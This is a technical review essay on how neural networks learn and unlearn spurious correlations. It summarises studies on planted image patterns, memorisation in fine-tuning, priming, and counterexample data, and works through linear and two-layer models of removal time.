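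The networks learned larger patterns more easily. Yang and colleagues measured a pattern's size by how far it moves an image in pixel space. On MNIST, the smallest mark moves an image by 1.0 and the strongest noise by 15.2. The correlation between a pattern's size and its average spurious score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is based on only seven patterns, and on MNIST the strongest noise is about twice the size of the next largest pattern, so it may account for much of the correlation there. Still, the linear model described earlier predicts a positive correlation, because a feature's initial speed of learning in that model grows with its squared size, which is about 230 times as large for the strongest noise as for the smallest mark.

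Fully connected networks, in which every pixel has its own weights, were the most susceptible. Only they learned the largest of the small marks from fewer than 100 images. A convolutional network needed slightly more, and the ResNets and VGG16 (another convolutional design) did not learn it. More parameters did not make a network more susceptible. VGG16 has 134 million and was slightly less affected than ResNets with under 2 million.

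Yang and colleagues conclude that networks which are more sensitive to their input are more susceptible, but their own test suggests the opposite. They blacked out random pixels and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Fully connected networks were the least sensitive, still giving the right answer a probability of about 0.9 with half of the non-zero pixels gone. A more likely explanation for their susceptibility is that they have separate weights for the corner of an image. Ordinary digits leave the corner black, so training on them does not counteract what the network learns there. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the dataset, because the ResNets and VGG16 were trained only on CIFAR-10.

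### Why a few images can be enough

The later version of the paper includes a linear regression model in which a small share of one class carries an extra pattern. Let S again be the change in output when the pattern is added. For a rare pattern, solving the model gives approximately

S = S_max × ps² / (ps² + v + λ)

Here p is the share of all training examples with the pattern, s² is the pattern's squared size, v is how much ordinary images vary in the direction of the pattern, and λ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). S_max depends mainly on how well the core feature predicts the label. If that feature predicts the label almost perfectly, little error is left for the pattern to correct, so S_max is small.

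S reaches half of its maximum when p = (v + λ)/s². Without weight decay, if s² is 500 times v, this takes 0.2% of the training set, or 120 images in MNIST. Three images would be enough only if s² were 20,000 times v. That is possible in the corner of an MNIST image, where v is close to zero, but much less likely in photographs, where every part of the image varies. When v and λ are both zero, a single marked image is enough if training runs long enough.

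The formula also suggests two remedies. Adding random noise to the training images raises v, and stronger weight decay raises λ, so with either one the pattern has to appear in more images to have the same effect. In the real networks, both remedies, at the right strength, lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither fully prevented the networks from learning the pattern. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, reduced the spurious score only at settings that also reduced test accuracy.

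### Seventy more epochs without the pattern

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation from networks trained with 3 to 100 images carrying the strongest noise. They deleted those images from the training set and trained the networks for another 70 epochs, as long as the first run. The spurious score stayed about the same on all three datasets. The curves for the original and retrained networks nearly overlapped, so the researchers shifted them apart in the plot to keep both visible.

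Influence functions also failed to remove the correlation. This method uses gradients to estimate how the weights would have differed without certain examples, then adjusts the weights accordingly. The first version of the paper lists this failure as one of its three main findings. The later version moves it to an appendix but reaches the same conclusion.

For these networks, removal takes more than 70 epochs, if it happens at all. But the new training data contained no images with the pattern, so nothing in them contradicted the correlation. The learning rate may also have helped the correlation persist. It had dropped from 0.01 to 0.00001 by the end of the first run, and if the second run continued at that rate, its steps were very small. The experiment is good evidence that deleting the images with the pattern and training further does not reliably remove the correlation. It did not measure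 how long removal would take with counterexamples.

### Three examples and 210 exposures

Over 70 epochs, the network gets 210 exposures to the three distinct examples. Yang and colleagues calculated the spurious score only at the end of training, so their experiment doesn't show how long installation took or whether it was faster than removal. The score could have passed the threshold after 2 epochs (6 exposures) or after 60 (180 exposures).

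The early exposures probably matter most. The marked images are correctly labelled zeros, so they produce almost no gradient once the network can recognise zeros, as in gradient starvation. Most of the 210 exposures may therefore have had little effect.

In the linear regression model, the effect of marked images depends on the total number of exposures, regardless of how many distinct images there are. With v and λ at zero, S approaches its final value with a time constant of 1/(ps²). Halving the number of marked images doubles the number of steps needed, so the total number of exposures stays the same. By this reasoning, 60 marked images seen once each would have the same effect as 3 seen 20 times each.

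A real network might treat these two cases differently. It can also recognise three repeated zeros by their own quirks, such as an unusual slant or a thick stroke. If it memorises them that way, less error is left for the pattern to correct. Sixty different zeros have no such quirks in common, so the pattern is a more useful clue. The later version of the paper offers some evidence of memorisation. It tests an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set, and the attack was generally more accurate on marked images when there were few of them. A direct test would hold the number of exposures constant and vary the number of distinct images.

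Dataset size also affects how quickly a correlation appears to form. Suppose a fine-tuning set of 500 examples contains 3 marked ones, and training lasts three epochs with batches of 128. The network gets 9 exposures to marked examples in 12 steps. In a dataset of 60,000, the same 9 exposures take about 1,400 steps. Measured only in steps, a correlation that needs 9 exposures would therefore seem to form more than a hundred times as fast in the small dataset.

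### Learning from a single exposure

Howard and Whitaker (2023) made an early claim that language models can learn from one exposure to an example, in the fast.ai blog post *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* They fine-tuned a model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the start of the third, but hardly changed during either epoch. Gradual learning would have produced a smooth decline, so the drops suggested that the model already recognised questions it had seen only once or twice.

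In one experiment, the learning rate varied within each epoch while the questions stayed in the same order. In the second epoch, the loss fell sharply on questions first seen when the learning rate was high, and rose again on questions first seen when it was low. This is good evidence that one exposure has a lasting effect, and that the size of the effect depends on the learning rate at the time.

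One exposure lowered the loss from 0.8 to 0.5, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right answer from 0.45 (e^(−0.8)) to 0.61. This is a real change but still far from perfect recall.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) applied a stricter test than earlier work in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They took two partly trained models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, inserted a passage of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) into a single batch, and continued training for 200 steps. With a batch size of 128, the larger model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of the passage, and larger batches lowered the number. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in the passage, the models reproduced about 5. Huang and colleagues call verbatim memorisation from one exposure an illusion. More than half of the apparent cases they examined were standard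 templates whose variable parts were usually given in the prompt.

These findings are compatible, because a model can become more confident about an answer long before it can recite a passage. The training also differed, since Howard and Whitaker fine-tuned on a narrow task and Huang and colleagues continued pretraining on general text.

If the fine-tuning data contain duplicates, a model can see the same example several times in one epoch. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that a model memorised 55% of the code samples tested after one epoch of fine-tuning, but extraction rates were higher for samples with duplicates in the data. The researchers could already extract 120 of 917 samples from one of the models before any fine-tuning, and 107 of these were software licences.

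### Repetition and dataset size

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small language models for up to three epochs on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 private values, such as email addresses, each with the text that came before it. They included each value 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the data. They then gave the model the preceding text and checked whether it produced the value. The table gives the lowest tested number of copies at which they recovered at least half of the values, with the maximum number of exposures in brackets.

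| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 copies (30) | 50 copies (150) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 copies (30) | 20 copies (60) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 copies (150) | 50 copies (150) |
| VaultGemma-1B | not reached at 50 (150) | not reached at 50 (150) |

The models differ by at least a factor of five even though they were given the same data. VaultGemma was pretrained with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one training sequence and adds noise to mask the remaining effect. When Noor and colleagues used differential privacy in fine-tuning, they recovered no values from any of the four models, even with 50 copies. Yang and colleagues had suggested the same method as a provable way to prevent rare spurious correlations, but warned that it can reduce accuracy. The loss varied from model to model in Noor and colleagues' tests.

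It is unclear whether larger models need fewer exposures. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models needed fewer among those with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and extrapolated that a model with 70 billion might memorise a sequence after two or three. But in the study of code models, the smaller models memorised more from the second epoch onwards. *ALIAS* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models tested at so few exposures, to write formal descriptions of software systems. After seeing half of the tasks three times each, the model scored 22.0% on those tasks and 14.0% on the others. On renamed versions of the tasks, the gap shrank from 8.0 points to 4.4, so part of what the model had learned depended on the original names.

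Noor and colleagues varied the number of copies but not the size of the dataset. Going from 10 copies to 50 increases both the number of copies and their share of the data fivefold, so the results cannot separate the two effects. Research from 2025 on data poisoning found that the absolute number of planted examples matters more than their share. This may be because, as in the linear regression model, adding more ordinary data doesn't weaken a pattern that the data do not oppose, and each pass through the dataset still includes the same number of exposures.

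### When a new text affects other answers

Recalling a text differs from relying on a spurious feature, because a model that memorises an email address has learned something about one context, whereas the Tony Blair classifier applied what it had learned to every pink background. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spread, which they call priming, in language models.

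Researchers wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each ending in one of 12 keywords. According to one text, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. While fine-tuning a model on other data, the researchers included one of these texts in each of 20 consecutive batches of eight examples, and they repeated the experiment separately for every text. After training on the vermilion text, the model was more likely to name vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for questions on other subjects, such as countries or jobs.

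The priming score is the average, over a set of unrelated prompts, of

probability of the keyword after training / probability before training

Unlike the spurious score, the priming score is a ratio, so it can be large even when the keyword is still rare. If the keyword's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the score is 100, but the model would still use the word only once in a thousand answers. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled answers from the model and confirmed that the keywords appeared more often.

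The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text. If the model gave the keyword a probability below about 0.001 before training, learning the text caused priming. Above that level, it caused very little. This pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Using a ratio to measure priming doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the 110 texts for each keyword share the same test prompts and the same starting probabilities on those prompts.

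In one experiment, the model saw the text only once every 20 batches, or once in 160 examples, and the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three presentations. Three is the number of exposures here, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiment it was the number of images. But the learned response here is a change in the probability of one word, which is much easier to produce than a shortcut that decides the answer.

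To test whether surprise causes priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest effects so that they led up to the keyword more gradually. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, but the models still learned the original texts. Because the researchers had picked the most extreme texts, some of the reduction could be regression to the mean. But two other ways of rewriting texts reduced priming less, which suggests that making the keyword less surprising does help.

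A second remedy was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes after learning. In PaLM-2, this cut priming, the text's effect on other answers, by a median of 96% and left memorisation of the text largely intact. Memorisation and priming are therefore at least partly separable, although Sun and colleagues could not explain why. The two increased together over the first five training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

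Priming could also affect how quickly a shortcut can be removed. Howard and Whitaker suggested that a model that has seen ten examples of a common relationship might give too much weight to a single counterexample. A counterexample to a strong shortcut is surprising almost by definition, so Sun and colleagues' results suggest that its effects could spread to many other inputs and weaken the shortcut. But Kirichenko and colleagues' image classifiers seem to have memorised their few counterexamples individually and kept using the shortcut elsewhere.

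## Which new data removes a spurious correlation

Kirichenko and colleagues quickly corrected their Waterbirds networks by refitting the last layer on balanced images, while Yang and colleagues' networks still responded to a planted pattern as strongly as before after 70 more epochs on images without it. The new data differed in kind, because the shortcut predicts the wrong label for half of a balanced set but is never contradicted by images that lack the feature. Much of the dispute over removal speed comes from comparing results across different kinds of data.

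### Four kinds of new data in the linear model

The two-feature linear model shows how large the effect of the data can be. Suppose earlier training left the spurious feature's contribution S at 0.9 and the core feature's contribution C near 0, with k = 0.01 and q = 1 as before. The training data then change in one of four ways.

| New data | S at t = 0.7 | S at t = 3 | S at t = 100 | C at t = 100 | S stays within 0.1 of zero from |
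|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 | never |
| Feature unrelated to the label (ρ = 0) | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.63 | t = 2.2 |
| Correlation weakened (ρ = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.53 | t = 216 |
| Correlation reversed (ρ = −0.9) | 0.00 | −0.80 | −0.73 | 0.19 | t = 1,160 |

If the feature is absent, its value is zero in every example. The gradient on its weight is the error multiplied by that value, so training on this data leaves S unchanged, and S has its full effect again when the feature reappears. Only weight decay can reduce S. With a decay rate of 0.0001, S would halve in about 6,900 units of time, which is 10,000 times as long as with unrelated data. Meanwhile, the core feature's weight, C, keeps growing and passes 0.9 at about t = 230. From then on, the model classifies every counterexample correctly even though S is still 0.9.

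Unrelated data are the balanced case described earlier, in which S halves every 0.69 units and reaches 5% of its starting value at t = 3.

With weakened data, S falls to about 0.5 within a few units and then declines with a time constant of about 134. Removal therefore looks quick over the first few units, but S takes much longer to drop below 0.1.

Training on reversed data brings S to zero at about t = 0.7 and then to −0.87, by which point the model has learned the opposite shortcut. S stays within 0.1 of zero for only 0.2 units, or about 220 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The new shortcut then takes as long to fade as the old one would have taken on the original data. With a threshold of 0.1, reversed data have the shortest removal time of the four, at 0.6 units, even though the model ends up almost as dependent on the feature as it was at the start.

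In the last three cases, S again settles near ρ(1 − C) within a few units of time, and any remainder fades only as C grows. If the core feature were as large as the spurious one (k = 1), reversed data would push S no lower than about −0.03. Overshoot therefore depends on the network learning the core feature slowly. A network that learned a good core feature in pretraining should be much less sensitive to the exact mix of new data.

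### The same images with and without the feature

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly compare absent and contradicted features in *Stable but Wrong*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a faint 4 × 4 pixel marker in the corner of every picture of a car. To measure reliance on the marker, they added it to 9,000 test images of things other than cars and counted how many predictions changed. Adding it changed 33.5% of predictions, compared with 1.2% before the model was trained with the marker.

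They then trained for five more epochs on 5,000 ordinary images per epoch plus 10, 50 or 200 extra images. Half of the extra images showed cars without the marker, and half showed other things with it, correctly labelled. The control used the same extra images, but none had the marker.

| Extra images | Counterexamples among them | Predictions changed, after counterexamples | Predictions changed, after the same images unmarked |
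|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 | about 25 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 | about 100 | 5.8% | 25.7% |

About 25 counterexamples removed 72% of the network's excess sensitivity to the marker relative to the clean network, and about 100 removed 86%. If each extra image appeared once per epoch, 25 counterexamples meant 125 exposures in roughly 200 steps. This is fast, but even 100 counterexamples left the network nearly five times as sensitive to the marker as it had been originally. Zhang and colleagues had chosen in advance to make the comparison at 50 images, and the difference was in the same direction in all five training runs.

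Sensitivity fell by about a quarter in the control, where the linear model predicts no change. The fall was no larger with 200 extra images than with 10, and randomly chosen images gave nearly the same result, so the ordinary images probably caused it. Part of the fall may reflect better recognition of cats and ships rather than less reliance on the marker. The measure counts predictions that flip, and as recognition improves, the marker flips fewer of them even if its effect on the network's output stays the same. The same mechanism lets the linear model classify counterexamples correctly with S at 0.9. Also, the corner of a real photograph is never entirely empty, so ordinary images can produce some gradient on the weights that respond to the marker.

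The experiment cannot detect overshoot, where the network learns the reverse correlation. In the extra images, the marker appears only on things that are not cars, so a network could learn that it predicts "not a car". That network would misclassify marked cars, but the test adds the marker only to images of other things, where the reversed rule causes no errors.

### A hundred examples or ten epochs

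Studies from 2019 and 2020 seem to differ widely on how many counterexamples are enough to remove a spurious correlation from a language network. Most use MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second (makes it true), contradicts it or does neither.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took networks trained on a standard dataset and fine-tuned them on a few examples from a "challenge" dataset built to expose a weakness. One challenge set adds the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. This doesn't change the right answer, but networks that associate negation with contradiction get many of these pairs wrong. ESIM, a network without BERT's large-scale pretraining, closed over 90% of the gap between its challenge accuracy and its ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning on only 100 challenge examples,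 equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data. The same happened with a set that adds "and true is true", and accuracy on ordinary examples stayed high in both cases.

These additions appear with every label, so the added words are unrelated to the answer within the challenge set, and the linear model predicts quick removal. However, the network saw each of the 100 examples at least five times, because fine-tuning ran until accuracy on the original task had gone five epochs without improving. The held-out challenge examples contained the same fixed phrase, so the network may have learned to ignore only that phrase and may still have been misled by "not" elsewhere.

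On two other challenge sets, one with spelling errors and one with very long first sentences, fine-tuning closed little of the gap. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in the networks themselves. In terms of the linear model, reducing S does not help when C cannot grow.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines counterexamples already in the original data. Networks trained on MultiNLI tend to predict that the first sentence of a pair entails the second if it contains all of the second's words. Among 393,000 training pairs, Tu and colleagues counted 727 in which the first sentence contains all of the second's words but does not entail it. They tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which the overlap rule is right half the time.

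Ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. With longer fine-tuning, the base version of BERT reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Ten epochs are about 123,000 steps at a batch size of 32. Over those steps, the network was trained on each of the 727 counterexamples ten times, an average of one counterexample every 17 batches.

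This probably took so long because the counterexamples in MultiNLI are surrounded by examples that support the shortcut. In the linear model too, S fades far more slowly on the original data than on data that break the correlation. The difficulty of the examples does not explain the delay, since accuracy quickly reached 100% when Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same kinds of networks directly on HANS examples.

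Other counterexamples are hard to learn from in any setting. PAWS is a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. Networks trained directly on PAWS struggled to reach about 90% even with 11,990 examples. The number of counterexamples required therefore depends on how hard the core feature is to learn and on what else is in the data.

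Tu and colleagues also removed counterexamples from MultiNLI, deleting pairs without entailment in order of word overlap, starting with the highest. After they had deleted 6.4% of the training set, about 25,000 pairs, most pretrained networks scored close to chance on HANS. Deleting as many random pairs had no such effect. Only 727 of the deleted pairs had complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap seem to have weakened the shortcut too.

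Removing 228 counterexamples from a paraphrase dataset of 364,000 question pairs lowered accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2% in a version of BERT trained on several datasets at once. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

### Overshoot and new shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generating it from 30 sentence templates, half of which contradict the overlap rule or a narrower version of it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. Four networks trained on MultiNLI almost always predicted "entailment", so their accuracy was nearly perfect where the rule held and mostly below 10% where it failed.

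The researchers then trained the networks again on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the same templates, about 8% the size of the original set. By their count, MultiNLI had 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so 11% of these were counterexamples. If the additions were split evenly, as HANS is, the share rose to 47%. Three of the four networks then did very well on HANS, and the fourth failed mainly on examples that require word order, which it cannot represent. Each network learned from the combined data from the start, so this experiment tests whether the added data prevents the shortcut and doesn't measure how long removal takes.

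To test whether the networks had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added training data. BERT did well on some of the templates it had not seen, such as those that begin with an adverb. But when they withheld the passive sentences that entail the second sentence and kept those that do not, BERT scored 0% on the withheld kind. Networks trained on MultiNLI alone had usually labelled such pairs "entailment", which was correct. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to label every passive as non-entailment. The old answer was wrong for every added passive, so this looks like the reversed case of the linear model, with overshoot confined to passives.

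Correction data can also contain unrelated shortcuts. Fine-tuning ESIM on 100 examples from Liu and colleagues' numerical reasoning set closed the whole gap, but accuracy on the original task fell substantially. The network had probably not learned arithmetic, since three simple rules score above 80% on the set. For example, over a third of the challenge examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of these had the label "neutral".

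Their reading comprehension tests had a similar result. The challenge set adds a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. After fine-tuning on 400 examples, one network closed more than 60% of the gap but did worse on ordinary paragraphs, very likely because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for questions about tables. A large pretrained network fine-tuned on 100 to 300 altered examples improved on altered examples but got worse on the originals.

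Engineers can control overshoot by choosing the training data and how long to train. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) describes a method that fine-tunes for three epochs on the full dataset, then for three more on "forgettable" examples as a stand-in for counterexamples. If these were all true counterexamples, ρ would be −1 in the second stage, and long training would install the reversed shortcut. The method uses a smaller learning rate in that stage, which should at least slow the overshoot. With enough shortcut-supporting examples mixed in to make the feature unrelated to the label, engineers don't need to stop training at the right moment.

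### Counterexamples that leave the shortcut intact

A network can fit some counterexamples to a shortcut without dropping the shortcut. Of the 261 cases in MultiNLI that McCoy and colleagues count as contradicting the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A network can fit these cases by keeping the rule and adding an exception for negation. A count of counterexamples can therefore overstate the evidence against a shortcut by a factor of two.

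Researchers have also asked people to rewrite examples so that the right answer changes, expecting the edits to change only core features. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a conference talk that summarises several studies, reports that this can strengthen a spurious correlation. After the rewriting, the share of contradictions among sentence pairs with a negation word rose from 52% to 66%, and the share of entailments among pairs with very high word overlap rose from 66% to 77%. The likely reason is that many people insert "not", the easiest way to turn a sentence into its opposite.

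Measured reliance on a shortcut also depends on the test. The same talk compares two tests of word overlap, using the base version of BERT with the same training. On HANS, BERT was right on 99.2% of pairs with entailment and 12.9% of those without, a gap of about 86 points. On high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI itself, the figures were 96.4% and 82.5%, a gap of about 14 points. HANS may exaggerate reliance on the shortcut because its sentences are also unfamiliar in other ways, so removing the shortcut could appear to take much longer on HANS than on ordinary text.

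### Training against many spurious correlations at once

All these methods require someone to know which feature is spurious. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training against some spurious correlations also protects a model against others. They started with multiple-choice questions about photographs that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to select errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. They then generated images with and without the suspected feature, and kept a case only if at least one of three models scored 30 points lower on the images with the feature.

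The SpuriVerse benchmark covers 124 spurious correlations, each with one original photograph and ten generated images that contain the misleading feature. The best of the 15 models tested scored 37.9% on the originals, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 70% of the correlations and tested them on correlations left out of training. Below, "unseen" means accuracy on original photographs from the test correlations, and "ordinary" means accuracy on questions without a known misleading feature.

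| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen 2.5 7B, unseen | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary, mixed | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

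Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions alone lowered it by only one or two points, so the loss comes from the misleading images. In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of misleading images in steps from 0% to 100% while keeping the size of the training set constant. Both models became more accurate on misleading images and less accurate on ordinary questions.

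Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that their ordinary performance had partly relied on shortcuts. Overshoot could also explain the loss on ordinary questions. The tempting answer is wrong in every misleading training image but usually right in ordinary questions, so a model could learn to distrust whatever looks obvious. Still, some of Qwen's improvement must come from better use of the image. It started with 35.2% of the unseen questions right, so rejecting its first choice every time would have scored at most 64.8%, and it reached 78.4%. A weaker habit of distrust could still account for the losses.

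A test without any training suggests these models already had much of what they needed. Telling Qwen to look for misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 37.9% to 51.6%, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. The models are small by 2026 standards, and each test set contained only about 25 original photographs, so one answer changes the accuracy in a single run by about four percentage points.

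### Where the linear account breaks down

The linear model adds the contributions of two separate features. This describes a marker in the corner of a photograph reasonably well, because the marker has nothing to do with whether the photograph shows a car. It describes "not" less well, because deciding whether "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs" requires the negation. He's talk calls such features necessary but not sufficient, meaning that the network has to use them in combination with the rest of the sentence.

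Breaking the correlation between a necessary feature and the label is not enough to stop a network from relying on the feature. In one experiment, researchers selected training pairs from MultiNLI so that high word overlap no longer predicted the label, but the network's accuracy still depended on overlap. According to He, sentence pairs with little overlap require different core features, which the network had rarely seen. In another experiment, erasing information about overlap from the network's activations also damaged its ability to do the task.

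Features can combine in image classifiers too. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), networks trained on Waterbirds mostly predict "waterbird" only when a waterbird appears on a water background. Changing the background then changes the prediction for a gull but not for a sparrow, so a single value of S can't describe the network's behaviour. A sum of two contributions could produce the same pattern if a constant shifted every prediction towards the more common label, "landbird", but the equations above have no such constant.

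Unlike the linear model, which starts with both features, a deep network also has to learn its features. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that learning a shortcut can degrade core features as well as strengthen spurious ones. Balanced data might therefore reduce S quickly but still leave the network with a worse core feature than it would have had without the shortcut.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) conflicts most sharply with the linear account. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers from scratch to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The spurious feature was whether the largest of the five is odd or even. A run succeeded if the network at some point correctly answered all 2,048 examples in a test where the spurious feature always gave the wrong answer. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

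| Training examples that fit the shortcut | ρ | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0% | 77% |

In the linear model, C grows fastest when ρ is 0, and the smallest network fits that prediction. The larger network instead learns the true rule only when the shortcut is informative. On a version of the task with three possible answers, where chance is one third, the two-layer network succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half of the time, in 93% when it was right 15% of the time, and in none when it was right a third of the time. It seems that the shortcut has to be right either more often or less often than chance for the network to learn the true rule.

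Chou and Hoang suggest that the vanishing gradients that cause gradient starvation help the larger network. By the end of training with ρ at 0.8, the counterexamples produced 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the examples that fit the shortcut, which may be enough to reorganise the network. They acknowledge that their measurements are correlations and do not prove this. Alternatively, the shortcut may be a step towards the answer, because a network that can tell whether one number is odd has part of what it needs to tell whether a sum is odd. The largest number would then be a necessary feature, like "not" in a sentence.

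The experiment shows that networks trained on data that don't support a shortcut can still fail to learn the rule that should replace it. It does not show that balanced data are a poor way to remove an existing shortcut, because none of these networks had one before training began. With stronger weight decay and ρ at 0.8, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later fell back almost to the score the shortcut alone would give.

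## Whether earlier training makes removal harder

In the linear model, only the current values of S and C affect what happens next, so a shortcut that has been at 0.9 for a thousand units of time disappears exactly as fast as one that has just reached 0.9. The model also has almost no savings, meaning that it relearns a mostly removed shortcut only slightly faster than it learned it the first time. With one spurious feature and ρ = 0.9, S takes 0.69 units to reach 0.45 from zero, and 0.64 units if an earlier shortcut left it at 0.045. The history of training can matter only if the network stores something that doesn't appear in its output, and a second layer of weights is enough to make this possible.

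### A shortcut in two layers

Suppose the spurious feature passes through two weights. The first, a, sets how strongly the network computes the feature, and the second, b, sets how much the output uses it, so the feature's contribution is S = ab. There is no core feature. Under squared loss, each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the other weight:

da/dt = b(ρ − S)

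db/dt = a(ρ − S)

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the equations combine into

dS/dt = 2S(ρ − S)

The extra factor of S slows learning when S is small, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, which is tiny. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, describes the same pattern in deep linear networks (several layers but no nonlinear operations), where long plateaus in error end in rapid drops.

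The table shows how S changes for a shortcut that starts at S = 0.0001. The network trains on data with ρ = 0.9 until S is almost 0.9, then trains on balanced data.

| Stage | ρ | Change in S | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 0.9 | 0.0001 to 0.45 | 5.1 |
| Removal of half | 0 | 0.9 to 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Removal of 95% | 0 | 0.9 to 0.045 | 10.6 |
| Relearning after 95% removal | 0.9 | 0.045 to 0.45 | 1.6 |
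| Return to the starting value | 0 | 0.9 to 0.0001 | 5,000 |

On balanced data, S now follows S₀/(1 + 2S₀t), where S₀ is its value at the switch, instead of decaying exponentially, so its decline keeps slowing. Halving S takes slightly less time than in the one-layer model (0.56 units instead of 0.69), but removing 95% of it takes 10.6 units instead of 3.0. With the same threshold of 0.1 for both directions, installation takes 3.9 units and removal takes 4.4.

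Relearning takes 1.6 units, compared with 5.1 the first time, so the savings are 68%. At S = 0.045 the network's output barely responds to the feature, but each weight is still 0.21, or 21 times its starting value of 0.01. If training on balanced data continues, the savings shrink slowly, to 43% after 100 units and 18% after 1,000.

In this model, training the shortcut for longer makes little difference to how long it takes to remove. S passes 0.899 before t = 10 and can't exceed 0.9, so removal takes almost the same time after 10 units of training as after 10,000. Even if training stops at S = 0.45, half the maximum, S still takes 3.9 units to fall to 0.1, compared with 4.4 from the maximum.

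Squared loss may hide an effect of earlier training, because its gradient falls to zero once the output matches the target. Under cross-entropy with a perfect correlation, S keeps growing. It reaches 5 after about 30 units (a probability of 99.3% for the predicted label) and 10 after about 1,260 units. On balanced data, S then takes 2.2 units to fall from 5 to 1, and 2.9 units to fall from 10 to 1. Training for 42 times as long therefore adds about a third to the removal time. The increase is small because counterexamples produce large gradients when the network is confidently wrong about them.

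The closest measurement in real networks agrees with this. As described earlier, Izmailov and colleagues found that the length of training made little difference to worst-group accuracy once they had refitted the last layer. However, they measured final accuracy rather than the speed of removal. Nobody seems to have measured that speed by training networks on the same shortcut for different lengths of time, then counting the steps needed to remove it with identical data.

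### Reversal and the stall at zero

When the correlation reverses, the second layer keeps S from crossing zero. With ρ = −0.9, S falls to 0.045 in 1.3 units, eight times as fast as on balanced data, and then approaches zero. Each weight's gradient scales with the other weight, so both gradients vanish as the weights shrink with S. The one-layer model overshot zero on the same data and reached −0.87.

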